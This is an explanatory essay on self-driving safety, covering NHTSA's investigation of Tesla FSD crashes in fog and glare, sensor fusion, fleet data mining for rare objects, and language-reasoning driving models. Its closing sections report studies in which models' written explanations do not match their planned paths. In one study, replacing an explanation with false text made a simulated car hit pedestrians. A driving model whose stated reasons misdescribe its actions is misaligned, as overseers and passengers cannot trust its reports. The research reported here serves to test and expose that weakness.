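NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency opened a preliminary investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after these crashes. By 18 March 2026, it had counted nine. It then replaced the preliminary investigation with an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either closes a case or presses for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars.

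In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the detector again missed the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These were confident errors until the system gave an alert, if it gave one. An alert just before impact indicates uncertainty, but it comes too late to help.

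Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began to develop an update to the detector the next day. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original detector and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

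The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The limits were not explained further. One possible difficulty is that when the detector misses fog, the car's log contains no fog flag to search for, which would make the crashes in which the detector failed the hardest to find.

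Nine crashes also do not give a crash rate, because Tesla has not published how far FSD drives in poor visibility. Human drivers crash in fog too, and these cases cannot show whether FSD does so more often. They are better evidence about the detector, whose only task in each case was to detect poor visibility.

### Why the detector can share the cameras' blindness

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla cannot answer this from the detector's output alone, because the detector flags nothing when it misses a condition. Tesla needs other evidence, such as crash reports, records of drivers taking over, tests in fog of known density, or recordings from older cars that still had radar.

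Fog shows why the problem arises. An object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance *d*:

*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ exp(−*βd*)

Here *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air and *β* measures how dense the fog is. If *β* is 0.03 per metre, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast and a car 100 metres ahead keeps 5%. At 5%, the image shows smooth grey where the car is, much as it might for an empty road under a dull sky. The object detector finds nothing, and a visibility detector has to infer from the same pixels that something could be missing.

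A classifier can often detect poor visibility from the image itself, because haze flattens contrast across the whole picture and glare leaves a bright patch. Judging how much haze or glare is too much is harder, since FSD handles many hazy and sunny images. Schmidt and colleagues had the same difficulty with light artificial fog, which was hard to detect but still degraded one network's performance.

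The detector could have a high average detection rate and still often fail to warn when FSD loses track of a vehicle ahead. Suppose the detector flags 900 of 1,000 foggy stretches of road, and FSD loses a vehicle ahead in 50 of the 1,000. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about five of those 50 losses would come without a warning. If the same patches of fog cause both failures, all 50 could. NHTSA asked for the detector's counts of hits, misses and false alarms, but it is more informative to know how often the detector gives a warning when FSD has lost something.

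Because fog and glare are common, false alarms are less of a problem for the detector than for monitors that look for rare objects. If visibility is poor for 2% of driving time, and the detector flags 95% of that time and 1% of the rest, about two-thirds of the flagged time has poor visibility. But most correct fog warnings are still followed by uneventful driving, so drivers may learn to ignore them.

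More training data also helps with only part of the problem. Images of fog can help the detector recognize fog, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. But if fog completely hides a car from the camera, the remaining uncertainty about the car is aleatoric, and reducing it requires a different measurement or a shorter distance to the car.

### What radar would add

Car radars use radio waves about four millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so fog and dust barely weaken them, whereas fog scatters the light that lidar uses. Sunlight does not dazzle radar either. Radar is also good at following a moving vehicle ahead, so it might well have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of one. It is less good at detecting crossing trailers like those in the Florida crashes, and less certain to help with pedestrians, who return a much weaker echo than vehicles.

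An independent sensor can also check the cameras. If radar tracks a car 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty lane, the mismatch is evidence of a camera problem. On an empty foggy road, however, there is no mismatch, so radar alone gives no early warning.

The main argument against radar concerns what the software should do when the sensors disagree. Musk told Electrek that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would therefore be safer than cameras with radar. In principle, an extra measurement cannot make the best estimate worse. If two sensors have independent errors of typical size *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and the software weights each by how reliable it is, the combined error is

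*σ* = 1 / √(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

which is always smaller than either. But the software has to know how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose that the camera's estimate of distance is typically off by 1 metre in clear air and 10 metres in fog, while the radar's is off by 3 metres in both.

| Method | Error in clear air | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10 m |
| Plain average of both | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
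| Best weighting | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

Musk's claim can be true in clear weather if the software combines the sensors crudely, because a plain average of their readings is then worse than the camera alone. In fog, even the plain average is much better than the camera alone. But to use the best weighting, the software must detect that the camera has degraded, so a car with radar still needs a visibility detector.

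False objects are a harder problem than imprecise distances. In fog, the cameras may be unable to confirm whether a radar echo comes from a stopped lorry or a bridge. If the car braked only when both sensors agreed, as Tesla's emergency braking did in 2016, it would ignore correct radar warnings when the cameras couldn't see the obstacle, but if either sensor were enough, it would brake for bridges. A car with only cameras also has to balance needless braking against missed obstacles. NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more misses.

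Musk conceded to Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla on this point, says such radar is now widely available. Better resolution would help the software distinguish a bridge overhead from a lorry in the lane, so the concession considerably weakens Musk's case for pure vision.

Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The document is not public, but Electrek, guessing from the title, thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss.

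### The photon-counting claim

Tesla's approach to glare is to make better use of its existing cameras. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the degradation glare causes.

The name suggests that the network receives the image sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. That processing compresses a wide range of brightness into fewer levels, which can remove a dark car near a low sun from the image. Using the raw readings is sensible because they might preserve it.

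"Eliminates" is too strong a word, because glare still destroys information. A pixel can record only a limited amount of light, and once it is full it captures no further detail. The number of photons reaching it also varies at random, typically by the square root of that number. Suppose that a car differs from its background by 200 photons at one pixel. Against 1,000 background photons, the variation is about 32 and the car stands out clearly. If sunlight scattered in the lens adds 40,000 more, the variation rises to about 200, as large as the difference between the car and its background. Combining many pixels reduces this problem but does not remove it. The claim also covers only glare, not fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

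Better images could also make the detector less reliable if Tesla had set its threshold for the older images. NHTSA asked whether the company had adjusted the detector for photon counting, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

### The investigation in December 2026

Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about needless braking. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In early December the investigation appeared to be still open, with no recall announced.

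The public may never see Tesla's explanation of how FSD performs in reduced visibility. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the explanation confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own cars. Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) that, in a separate case brought by the *Washington Post*, a federal judge ruled that software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential. Without those details, outsiders cannot check Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

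## Searching fleet data for rare examples

When engineers learn that their software misreads fog, crossing trailers or towed pickups, they need recordings of those things to retrain and test it. Large fleets have probably captured some. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati. That is about 4.4 million hours, nearly all of it uneventful. Watching even one hour in a thousand would take more than 500 people a full working day, so developers rely on software to choose which recordings to keep.

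### From a recording to a new release

Tesla has described its method publicly since 2019. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the training of Tesla's neural networks, called it the "data engine" in a talk transcribed by pharath in *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. One of his examples was a car with a bicycle on a rear rack. The detector correctly reported a car and a bicycle, but the planner needed a single object because the bicycle could only go where the car went.

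Karpathy's team took a few images of such racks and asked the fleet for more like them. A Tesla patent first filed in 2018, Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, explains how such a request can work. Engineers collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples of what they want and train a small "trigger classifier" on them. They send it to the cars by radio, without changing the driving software. The classifier does not analyse the camera image from scratch. It takes the list of numbers *z* that an intermediate layer of the car's own network has already computed, and calculates

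score = *w* · *z* + *b*

where *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the car uploads the recording. Engineers can add conditions, such as one upload every 30 minutes at most, or only at dawn and dusk. With 1,024 numbers in *z*, each score takes about a thousand multiplications, so a car can run dozens of triggers at once. A patent does not prove that a company uses a method, but Tesla's talks describe much the same steps. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, one such request brought in tens of thousands of images of partly hidden stop signs.

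Next, a person or a larger model checks that the recording shows the intended case, and someone labels it. For the bicycle racks, Tesla's labellers marked the car and bicycle as one car. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) reports that Tesla employed its own labellers in the United States but began to automate the work because they could not keep up with the training data. Engineers then add the new examples to the training set, retrain the network, test it and release it to the cars.

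For the tests, Tesla keeps its old failures. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* lists the creation of "unit tests" from wrong predictions as one step of the loop. These are small checks that engineers can repeat on every later version. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, described running the latest networks on failures from a year earlier. A later talk, Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, gives the example of a pedestrian walking a dog at night. The old software passed too close and the driver intervened, while the new software gave the pedestrian more room. (Since the new path differs from the recorded one, Tesla uses a neural network to generate what the cameras would have recorded.)

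Such replays can show whether fixing one error has caused another. But if the test scenes come from the same triggers as the training scenes, an error that no trigger catches will be missing from both, and the test results will look good despite that error.

### What sets off a trigger

The patent's classifiers detect things engineers have already named, while other triggers detect evidence of a mistake, whatever its cause. Tesla had spent four months developing more than 200 triggers by June 2021, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021).

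| Trigger | What sets it off | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Driver intervention | The driver brakes, steers or takes over | The driver is not watching, or there is no driver |
| Sensor disagreement | Two cameras, or a camera and a radar, give different results | Both sensors miss the object |
| Disagreement over time | A label changes implausibly, or a forecast turns out wrong | The same error persists in every frame |
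| Silent model | A network that does not control the car predicts something other than what happens | The prediction comes true for the wrong reasons |
| Search | An image resembles a description or a sample image | Nobody thinks of searching for the object |

Driver interventions are easy to collect, but they are noisy evidence because people also take over to change their route. They also depend on an attentive driver, so a developer that removes the driver loses this source. In the Williston crash, the driver never braked for the trailer. Other Tesla owners had presumably braked for crossing trucks many times, and each time could have supplied a recording.

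Tesla's triggers in 2021 included disagreements between cameras and disagreements between camera and radar. The cars it was starting to build without radar could supply only the first kind. Removing the radar therefore had a less obvious drawback, since Tesla had used it to find the cameras' errors as well as to drive the car.

Checks that compare a model's outputs over time need no second sensor. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) tested simple rules, such as flagging an object in a video when its class changes rapidly. The rules found errors that the model had made with high confidence, which monitors based on uncertainty would not detect. Corrections that the rules generated automatically improved the models' quality by up to 46% in relative terms. The same rule would have flagged Uber's log from Tempe, where the classification switched repeatedly between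 "vehicle" and "other".

In what Tesla calls shadow mode, the silent model makes predictions without controlling the car. Karpathy's 2019 example was a network that predicts when another vehicle will cut in. Tesla first collected recordings from its cars in which another vehicle moved into their lane. Software then went back to an earlier moment in each recording and added a label such as "cuts in 1.3 seconds from now". This produced about half a million labelled images without manual work. Tesla next ran the trained network silently in customers' cars and collected the cases where it predicted a cut-in that did not happen, or missed one that did. The company let the network influence the driving only after several rounds of this. Tesla went through seven rounds for its camera-only system of 2021.

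This method suits the errors that Cruise and Waymo made with the bus and the pickup, because a wrong forecast shows up within seconds. But the recording helps only the next version of the software, and the car that makes it still has to handle the encounter with the old version.

In 2021, Karpathy doubted that software could invent the triggers. He said general triggers would not match the ways a network fails, and that the difficulty of tunnel entrances was something "that you as a person have to intuit". Human intuition also has gaps. In 2019, he said he had not known one could find a "truck on truck on truck" until he saw the fleet's images.

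### Waymo's search for rare vehicles

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo tried to find rare objects without specifying in advance which kinds to look for. They used a public dataset of 1,150 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, and trained their detector on human labels for a tenth of the training scenes. They hid the labels for the rest to simulate unlabelled data. Each selection method could then be used to choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, to receive human labels. A track is one object followed through a recording, and labelling tools let a person mark a whole track at once.

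If a person labels only the unusual trailer in a scene, the cars around it have no labels, and a detector trained on the scene would learn to treat them as background. The researchers therefore used either the detector itself or a stronger offline model to label everything else.

Their main method measures how common an object's features are. The detector draws a box around each object it finds. Software cuts out the features inside the box, compresses them into a shorter list *x* and passes the list to a normalizing flow, which estimates its density *p*(*x*) among all the objects found. The rareness score is

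*r* = −ln *p*(*x*)

so an object whose features are a thousand times less dense than another's scores 6.9 points higher. Earlier attempts to find strange images with flows had often failed because the flows worked on raw pixels and mostly learned local patterns in them. Features from a trained detector carry more information about what an object is. The rarest tracks in the dataset included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. A few were ordinary objects with faulty labels, which are also worth finding.

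A second method uses an ensemble of five detectors and measures the variance of their confidence scores for each object. Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or that it is hard to see, so Jiang and colleagues kept only objects with more than 200 lidar points and less than 50 metres away. They used vehicles longer than seven metres as a stand-in for rare ones. The filter raised the share of these vehicles among the chosen tracks from 13.7% to 24.6%. Random choice gave 2.6%, the flow alone 30.6%, and the flow with the filter 31.9%.

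The researchers then retrained the detector with each set of new labels. The table gives its average precision on all vehicles and on the long ones.

| Selection rule | All vehicles | Over 7 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Largest predicted boxes | 0.865 | 0.498 |
| Worst errors, found with the hidden labels | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Flow | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Flow, with the offline model's labels | 0.906 | 0.533 |
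| Flow and filter, with the offline model's labels | 0.904 | 0.571 |
| No selection: human labels for everything | 0.895 | 0.602 |

The third row is the best reason to separate rareness from difficulty. Jiang and colleagues used the hidden labels to pick the tracks on which the detector was most wrong or least confident. Even with this information, which no developer has for unlabelled data, the result on long vehicles was slightly worse than with random choice. They explain that this rule favours objects that are hard to see, for which more examples do not help. A trigger that simply collects a network's errors could waste much of a labelling budget in the same way.

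Choosing the largest boxes worked better than the flow alone on long vehicles, as expected, since the test measured length. But that rule did worse on vehicles overall and would miss unusual objects of normal size.

### What the 30.97% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that their method improves performance on rare objects by 30.97%. This matches the relative rise in average precision on vehicles over seven metres, from 0.436 to 0.571. The absolute gain was 0.135, about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The baseline detector was trained with the offline model's labels but without the 1,268 selected tracks, so the comparison measures the effect of selecting those tracks and having people label them. With 6% of the remaining tracks selected instead of 3%, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels, on both common and long vehicles.

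That is a large gain from a small amount of labelling, but length is a rough proxy for rarity. Buses and lorries are common on many roads, while the towed pickup in Phoenix, at about six metres, would have counted as a regular vehicle. The filter could also cause problems if a developer used it for smaller objects, because a loose tyre may return fewer than 200 laser points even in plain view. The dataset covers about six hours of driving. The researchers acknowledge that a larger one would be more informative, and an object that is rare in six hours may appear every day in a fleet.

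### Searching by description

Since then, vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have made it possible to search recordings by typing a phrase. The model converts the phrase into a list of numbers *a* and each image into a list *b*, and ranks the images by how closely the two point in the same direction:

similarity = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Developers can compute the lists for all their images in advance, which makes each new search fast.

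To measure how well this works, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, combined 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, had people inspect every image for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, horse-drawn carriages and firefighters, which took eight months. Some classes appear in fewer than 50 images. Many earlier collections of corner cases, including CODA, used software to pick out promising scenes first. Embacher and colleagues object that this filtering can drop the images that software finds difficult and makes rare objects look more common than they are.

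The best text search reached a mean average precision of 14.27%, and the best search with five sample images reached 8.31%. For each correct image in a ranked list, average precision takes the share of results up to and including that image that are correct, then averages these shares. If the only two correct images rank first and tenth, for example, average precision is (1/1 + 2/10)/2, or 60%.

The benchmark also reports an easier measure to interpret, the share of a class's *K* correct images that appear in the first *K* results. The best method averaged 17.91%. If 50 of the roughly 79,000 test images show a wheelchair, a search with that score puts about nine of them in its first 50 results, while a random list of 50 would probably contain none. Text search is therefore useful to an engineer who wants some training examples, but it can't establish that the remaining recordings contain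 no wheelchairs.

The top results included errors. A search for medical staff returned medical vehicles, one for open bonnets returned cars with their boots and doors open, and one for fog returned dirty windscreens. Small objects were also a problem. In the category that includes balls, shopping carts and office chairs, the median object fills less than 28 by 28 pixels. The best method handled high-resolution images and compared the search phrase with separate patches of each image, whereas most of the others reduced the image to a single summary. Training one of the weaker models on the new labels raised its mean average precision from 9.14% to 12.06%, which is still low.

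Industrial searches combine several methods. Xu and colleagues at Waymo applied written rules to automatic labels, for instance to find vehicles cutting in aggressively, and used Google's Gemini model to search for specific rare objects. They selected 6,888 miles from 6,391,012 miles of driving. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, or roughly 0.03% of all the miles driven, which the dataset gives as the frequency of its scenes. This figure excludes rare events that the search missed, so the true share could be higher.

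Other dataset developers use a model to score the scenes. For *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro examined 30-second clips, with one front-camera image per second, and rated their value from 1 to 10. It had to describe the scene and the car's behaviour, identify anything unusual and assess whether that had affected the car. Requiring a reaction filters out harmless oddities, but it can also exclude a confident error if the car does not react to the danger. For example, a clip of the Williston car that ended just before the impact would have shown no change in its driving.

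*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used written descriptions to find rare scenes. A language model extracted the elements of each scene, and software ranked the scenes by the inverse document frequency of those elements, a measure from text search. The usual formula gives an element that occurs in *n* of *N* scenes a score of ln(*N*/*n*), so one found in 10 of 100,000 scenes scores 9.2 and one found in half of them scores 0.7. An object that no description mentions gets no score. People then checked the top-ranked scenes and chose 1,000.

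Cost limits how much footage a developer can search this way. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) combines a detector that accepts free-text descriptions with several vision-language models and reconciles the models' answers, all on consumer hardware. It reports marginal costs about 97% below those of cloud services. Reconciling the answers can filter out one model's mistakes, but not mistakes the models share.

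### When a strange object looks familiar

Waymo's rareness score and Tesla's trigger classifiers both depend on features from a driving network. A tiger with nearly the same features as a crouching person would therefore get just as low a rareness score. No car would upload its image for labelling, so the retrained network would make the same error. This cycle of collection and retraining can run for years without correcting such an error, while the network steadily improves on objects it already partly recognises.

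Missed objects are even harder to find. Jiang and colleagues take features only from inside the detector's boxes, so an object without a box never gets a rareness score. Comparing five detectors helps only if at least one of them finds the object, because an object that all five miss never enters the ranking. If one detector gives the object a score of 0.9 and the other four miss it, the variance is 0.13, which is high enough to stand out.

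One of Waymo's results suggests that the problem is partly due to missing boxes rather than the features. The researchers also computed rareness for human-labeled objects, including those the detectors had missed, and the detectors missed far more of the rare objects than of the common ones. Many missed objects therefore have unusual features, and a miner could flag them if given their locations. Lidar clusters, which need no class labels, could supply some of those locations.

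Tesla's patent describes a remedy for cases where a trigger classifier may miss an object from certain angles. If enough cars upload images from the same place, the server can tell every nearby car to do so too, whatever its own classifier's score. This would collect views of an obstacle that the classifier fails to recognise. But the classifier must first recognise the obstacle on some cars, and the obstacle must stay in place, unlike a pickup behind a moving tow truck.

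If an object has no unusual features and no nearby car recognises it, a developer learns of the error only from an outside signal, such as another sensor, a later frame, a human or a collision. In Tempe, the system changed its label for the object several times in later frames before the impact. In Williston, neither sensor identified the trailer and the driver did not react, so the crash was the first sign of the error.

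### What offline models add

Developers can reasonably reply that they can get much of the outside signal from the recording itself. An offline model runs in a data centre after the drive, so it can be far larger than one that must run in real time, and it can use the whole recording. A distant object may return only three laser points at first but thousands when the car passes it ten seconds later. The offline model can follow the object back through the recording and label it in the early frames, where the car's software missed it. TechTalks quotes Karpathy as calling this "the benefit of hindsight". Tesla's system also used radar data and human corrections.

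According to Motional's *Technically Speaking*, the robotaxi developer finds errors by comparing what the car detected with what its offline system found. It makes the missed objects searchable and collects them in a special training set. This finds objects for which the car's software drew no box, without waiting for a collision. Waymo (2021) used an offline model to label a large public dataset for motion prediction.

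However, offline labeling works better for hard objects than for rare ones, as Waymo's experiment shows. With offline labels for 90% of the training scenes, the detector reached about 0.91 on vehicles of regular size, slightly more than the 0.90 with human labels throughout. On long vehicles it reached only 0.436, against 0.602 with human labels. The offline model had learned from the same human-labeled tenth of the data as the detector, so although it had more laser points on an unusual trailer once the car had driven past, it had no more examples of such trailers to learn from.

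Those figures describe detectors trained on the offline labels, not the labels themselves. Current offline models have much broader training and should do better, but the low scores on SearchAD are still a reason not to rely on them to recognise every rare object. Hindsight is more dependable for checking things other than an object's class, such as whether a vehicle went where the software predicted.

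People can label images without relying on a model, but only in small samples. SearchAD's annotators spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total. A single camera recording ten images a second produces as many images in less than 12 hours. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. If a network makes a certain mistake in one image out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

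## Driving models that reason in language, tested on rare scenes

Labelling more recordings corrects an error only after it has been discovered. Another approach is to give the car general knowledge, so that engineers don't have to foresee every strange object. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, argued for this approach to Tech Brew in February 2026. He compared collecting edge cases to a game of Pokémon that nobody can finish, because new ones keep appearing. He said that a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through an unfamiliar situation.

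A neural network might learn some of this ability from the internet. A driving dataset may contain no horse and cart, but photographs and descriptions of horses are plentiful online, and a model trained on them may have learned that horses are slow and can bolt. Vision-language models, which developers already use to search recordings, are trained on this broader data. A vision-language-action model also plans a path for the car.

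### From camera frames to a sentence and a path

Unlike a system with separate stages, an end-to-end driving network needs no list of objects, so a horse and cart can change the car's path even if the network has no class for it. But most of these networks learn by imitating recorded human driving, which contains few rare events and rewards shortcuts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one such shortcut. A car's speed usually changes little from one moment to the next, so a network can do well in training by keeping the current speed. On the road, it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

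NVIDIA's Alpamayo models add language to an end-to-end driver. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the network receives recent images from two front cameras and a record of the car's own motion. An encoder turns the images into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes a short explanation, for example that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. Finally, a smaller network plans about six seconds of driving. It starts with random values for acceleration and steering at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and refines them in ten steps:

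new plan = old plan + 0.1 × *v*(old plan, images and motion, explanation)

Here *v* is a correction the network has learned to compute. The explanation is one of its inputs, so different wording can produce a different path, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the path will match the explanation.

NVIDIA used 700,000 labelled video clips to teach the model to write explanations. Much of the labelling was automatic, and a labelling model given a whole clip may cite as a cause something that happened after the driver acted. NVIDIA therefore had it look for causes only in the first two seconds and use the next six to identify the driver's decision.

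### Waymo's test on rare scenes

The rare scenes that Xu and colleagues mined from Waymo's driving have become a common test for such models. The 4,021 scenes are each 20 seconds long and fall into categories such as construction, cut-ins, and animals or debris on the road. Waymo keeps the answers for 1,505 of them hidden. A model receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go straight, left or right, and must plan the next five seconds of driving.

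Human raters scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a serious fault, such as a near miss or a late reaction, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A model whose path stays close to a rated path gets that path's rating. Otherwise its score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1), for *d* above 1

where *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted sideways distance three seconds ahead is one metre, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores 6.3. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

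*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) had the highest published score in October 2026, 8.135. It used Alpamayo 1.5 with a controller that adjusts how strongly the explanation influences the path. *DriveMA* (2026) came second with only a very brief statement of the intended manoeuvre.

| Method | Language written before the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | None | 7.543 |
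| Poutine | Reasoning | 7.986 |
| RAP | None | 8.043 |
| DriveMA | Brief manoeuvre | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | Reasoning | 8.135 |

Models that write text lead the table narrowly, but the score is a poor measure of disastrous failures. A path straight into a pedestrian still scores 4. If a model went from perfect to disastrous in one scene out of a hundred, its average would fall by only about 0.06, roughly the gap between first and second place.

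The test also makes hazards easier to notice than they are on the road. Raters picked a moment when the recorded vehicle had already begun to react, and the model receives that vehicle's recent motion, which may be a clue that something is wrong.

### From recorded scenes to simulated driving

Waymo's test is open-loop, meaning the car never follows the planned path, so small errors cannot build up. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and software redraws the camera images from wherever the car ends up.

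NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 with and without explanations. On difficult recordings, the version without explanations planned paths that were an average of 0.994 metres from the human driver's over six seconds. The error fell to 0.928 metres with brief descriptions of the car's actions and to 0.868 metres with full explanations, a reduction of about 13%. On ordinary recordings, the improvement was about 5%. These figures count only the planned path closest to the human driver's out of six, whereas a real car has to choose one.

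Across 75 demanding simulated scenes, the car left the road in 17% without explanations and 11% with them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they did not brake or swerve in response to the simulated car as people in traffic would.

Seo and Joa tested the explanation's effect more directly by removing it from Alpamayo 1.5 and changing nothing else. They used 300 scenes in the same simulator, AlpaSim, and counted a scene as passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

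| Explanation | Scenes passed | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 243 | 21 |
| Unchanged | 252 | 13 |
| Influence adjusted by the controller | 262 | 7 |

Each version drove each scene only once, so some of these differences may be luck, but they suggest that explanations help on balance and sometimes mislead. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that was not possible on that road, and the unmodified model followed it. In the open-loop test, however, removing the explanation made the paths 3.3% more accurate. A developer who had relied only on recorded scenes would have wrongly concluded that the explanation should be removed.

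However, a planner can drive well in simulation without using language. KE:SAI took less than a day to train a planner that writes no text, using about 1,800 hours of public data. The planner scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, with 68 million parameters to Alpamayo's 10 billion. About seven hours of its training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped. The comparison also doesn't isolate rare objects, where broad knowledge should matter most.

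### Answers that do not depend on the picture

A driving model's explanation is useful only if it describes what is in front of the car. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanations of 12 vision-language models do this, using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about road scenes. They gave the models clear images, completely black images, and images degraded in 15 different ways, such as by fog or a failed camera.

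On multiple-choice questions about how a particular road user was moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. People got 93.3% with clear images. GPT-4o apparently guessed from the wording, since each question named the camera that showed the road user and gave its position in the image. One version of another model, Qwen2-VL, scored about the same as GPT-4o with clear images, at 60.0%, but fell to 23.5% without images, so it had been using them.

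The models also seldom mentioned that an image was damaged unless the question did. When the question mentioned darkness, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by about 13 percentage points. Xie and colleagues found that models given such prompts became more uncertain, and some answered that they could not tell. That is often the right answer for a car, but it depended on a prompt that had already identified the problem, and a car would need something like Tesla's visibility detector to supply one.

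Those models are now old, and newer driving models do respond to what the cameras show. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). When a model named an object as the reason for its manoeuvre, they erased that object from the images. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, and others named by two more models. None of the explanations given for the edited images treated the erased object as still there.

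This is good evidence that the explanations use the images, but it covers only objects the model had already recognised, so it doesn't show how often an explanation omits a strange object in plain view. Explanations can also mention things that don't exist. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found invented objects in 60–72% of explanations from the ORION model and 3–21% of those from the Alpamayo models. Unfamiliarity with the simulator may have raised the Alpamayo models' rates, but ORION was trained on data from that simulator.

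### When the path does not match the explanation

Even an accurate explanation may not describe what the car is about to do. Manalu and colleagues collected 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 generated text stating that the car would move left or right. The planned path ended on the stated side in 71 of them, about the rate expected by chance. For another model, AutoVLA, the text and path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset.

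The measure is crude because it uses only the end of the path. A car that nudges right around a parked lorry may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, so some of the 84 mismatches may not be real contradictions. But a passenger or engineer who reads "nudge right" learns almost nothing about which side the car will end up on.

Both research groups also replaced the models' explanations to see whether the path would change. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision, the path moved about 19% as far as it did when they blanked out the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger effect in their simulator. With its own explanations, the model always stopped for a pedestrian near the kerb. When they substituted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, it hit the pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the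 middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

The two results are compatible. The meaning of the text affects the path in both, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the text had more influence than it would have on real roads because the unfamiliar graphics weakened the model's use of the images.

ORION's explanations usually matched its driving, but replacing one with the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened the planned path by 0.85 metres. Replacing it with a real explanation that had accompanied braking shortened the path by only 0.44 metres. The explanations and the driving seem to have matched because both depended on the same images, not because the text guided the car.

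Developers therefore face a trade-off. When the model's text strongly influences its driving, a false statement that the road is clear can cause a crash. Weakening that influence reduces this risk, but then nobody can use the text to check why the car acts as it does. In either case, a fluent explanation can make a confident error harder to spot because it gives a plausible reason for a wrong action.

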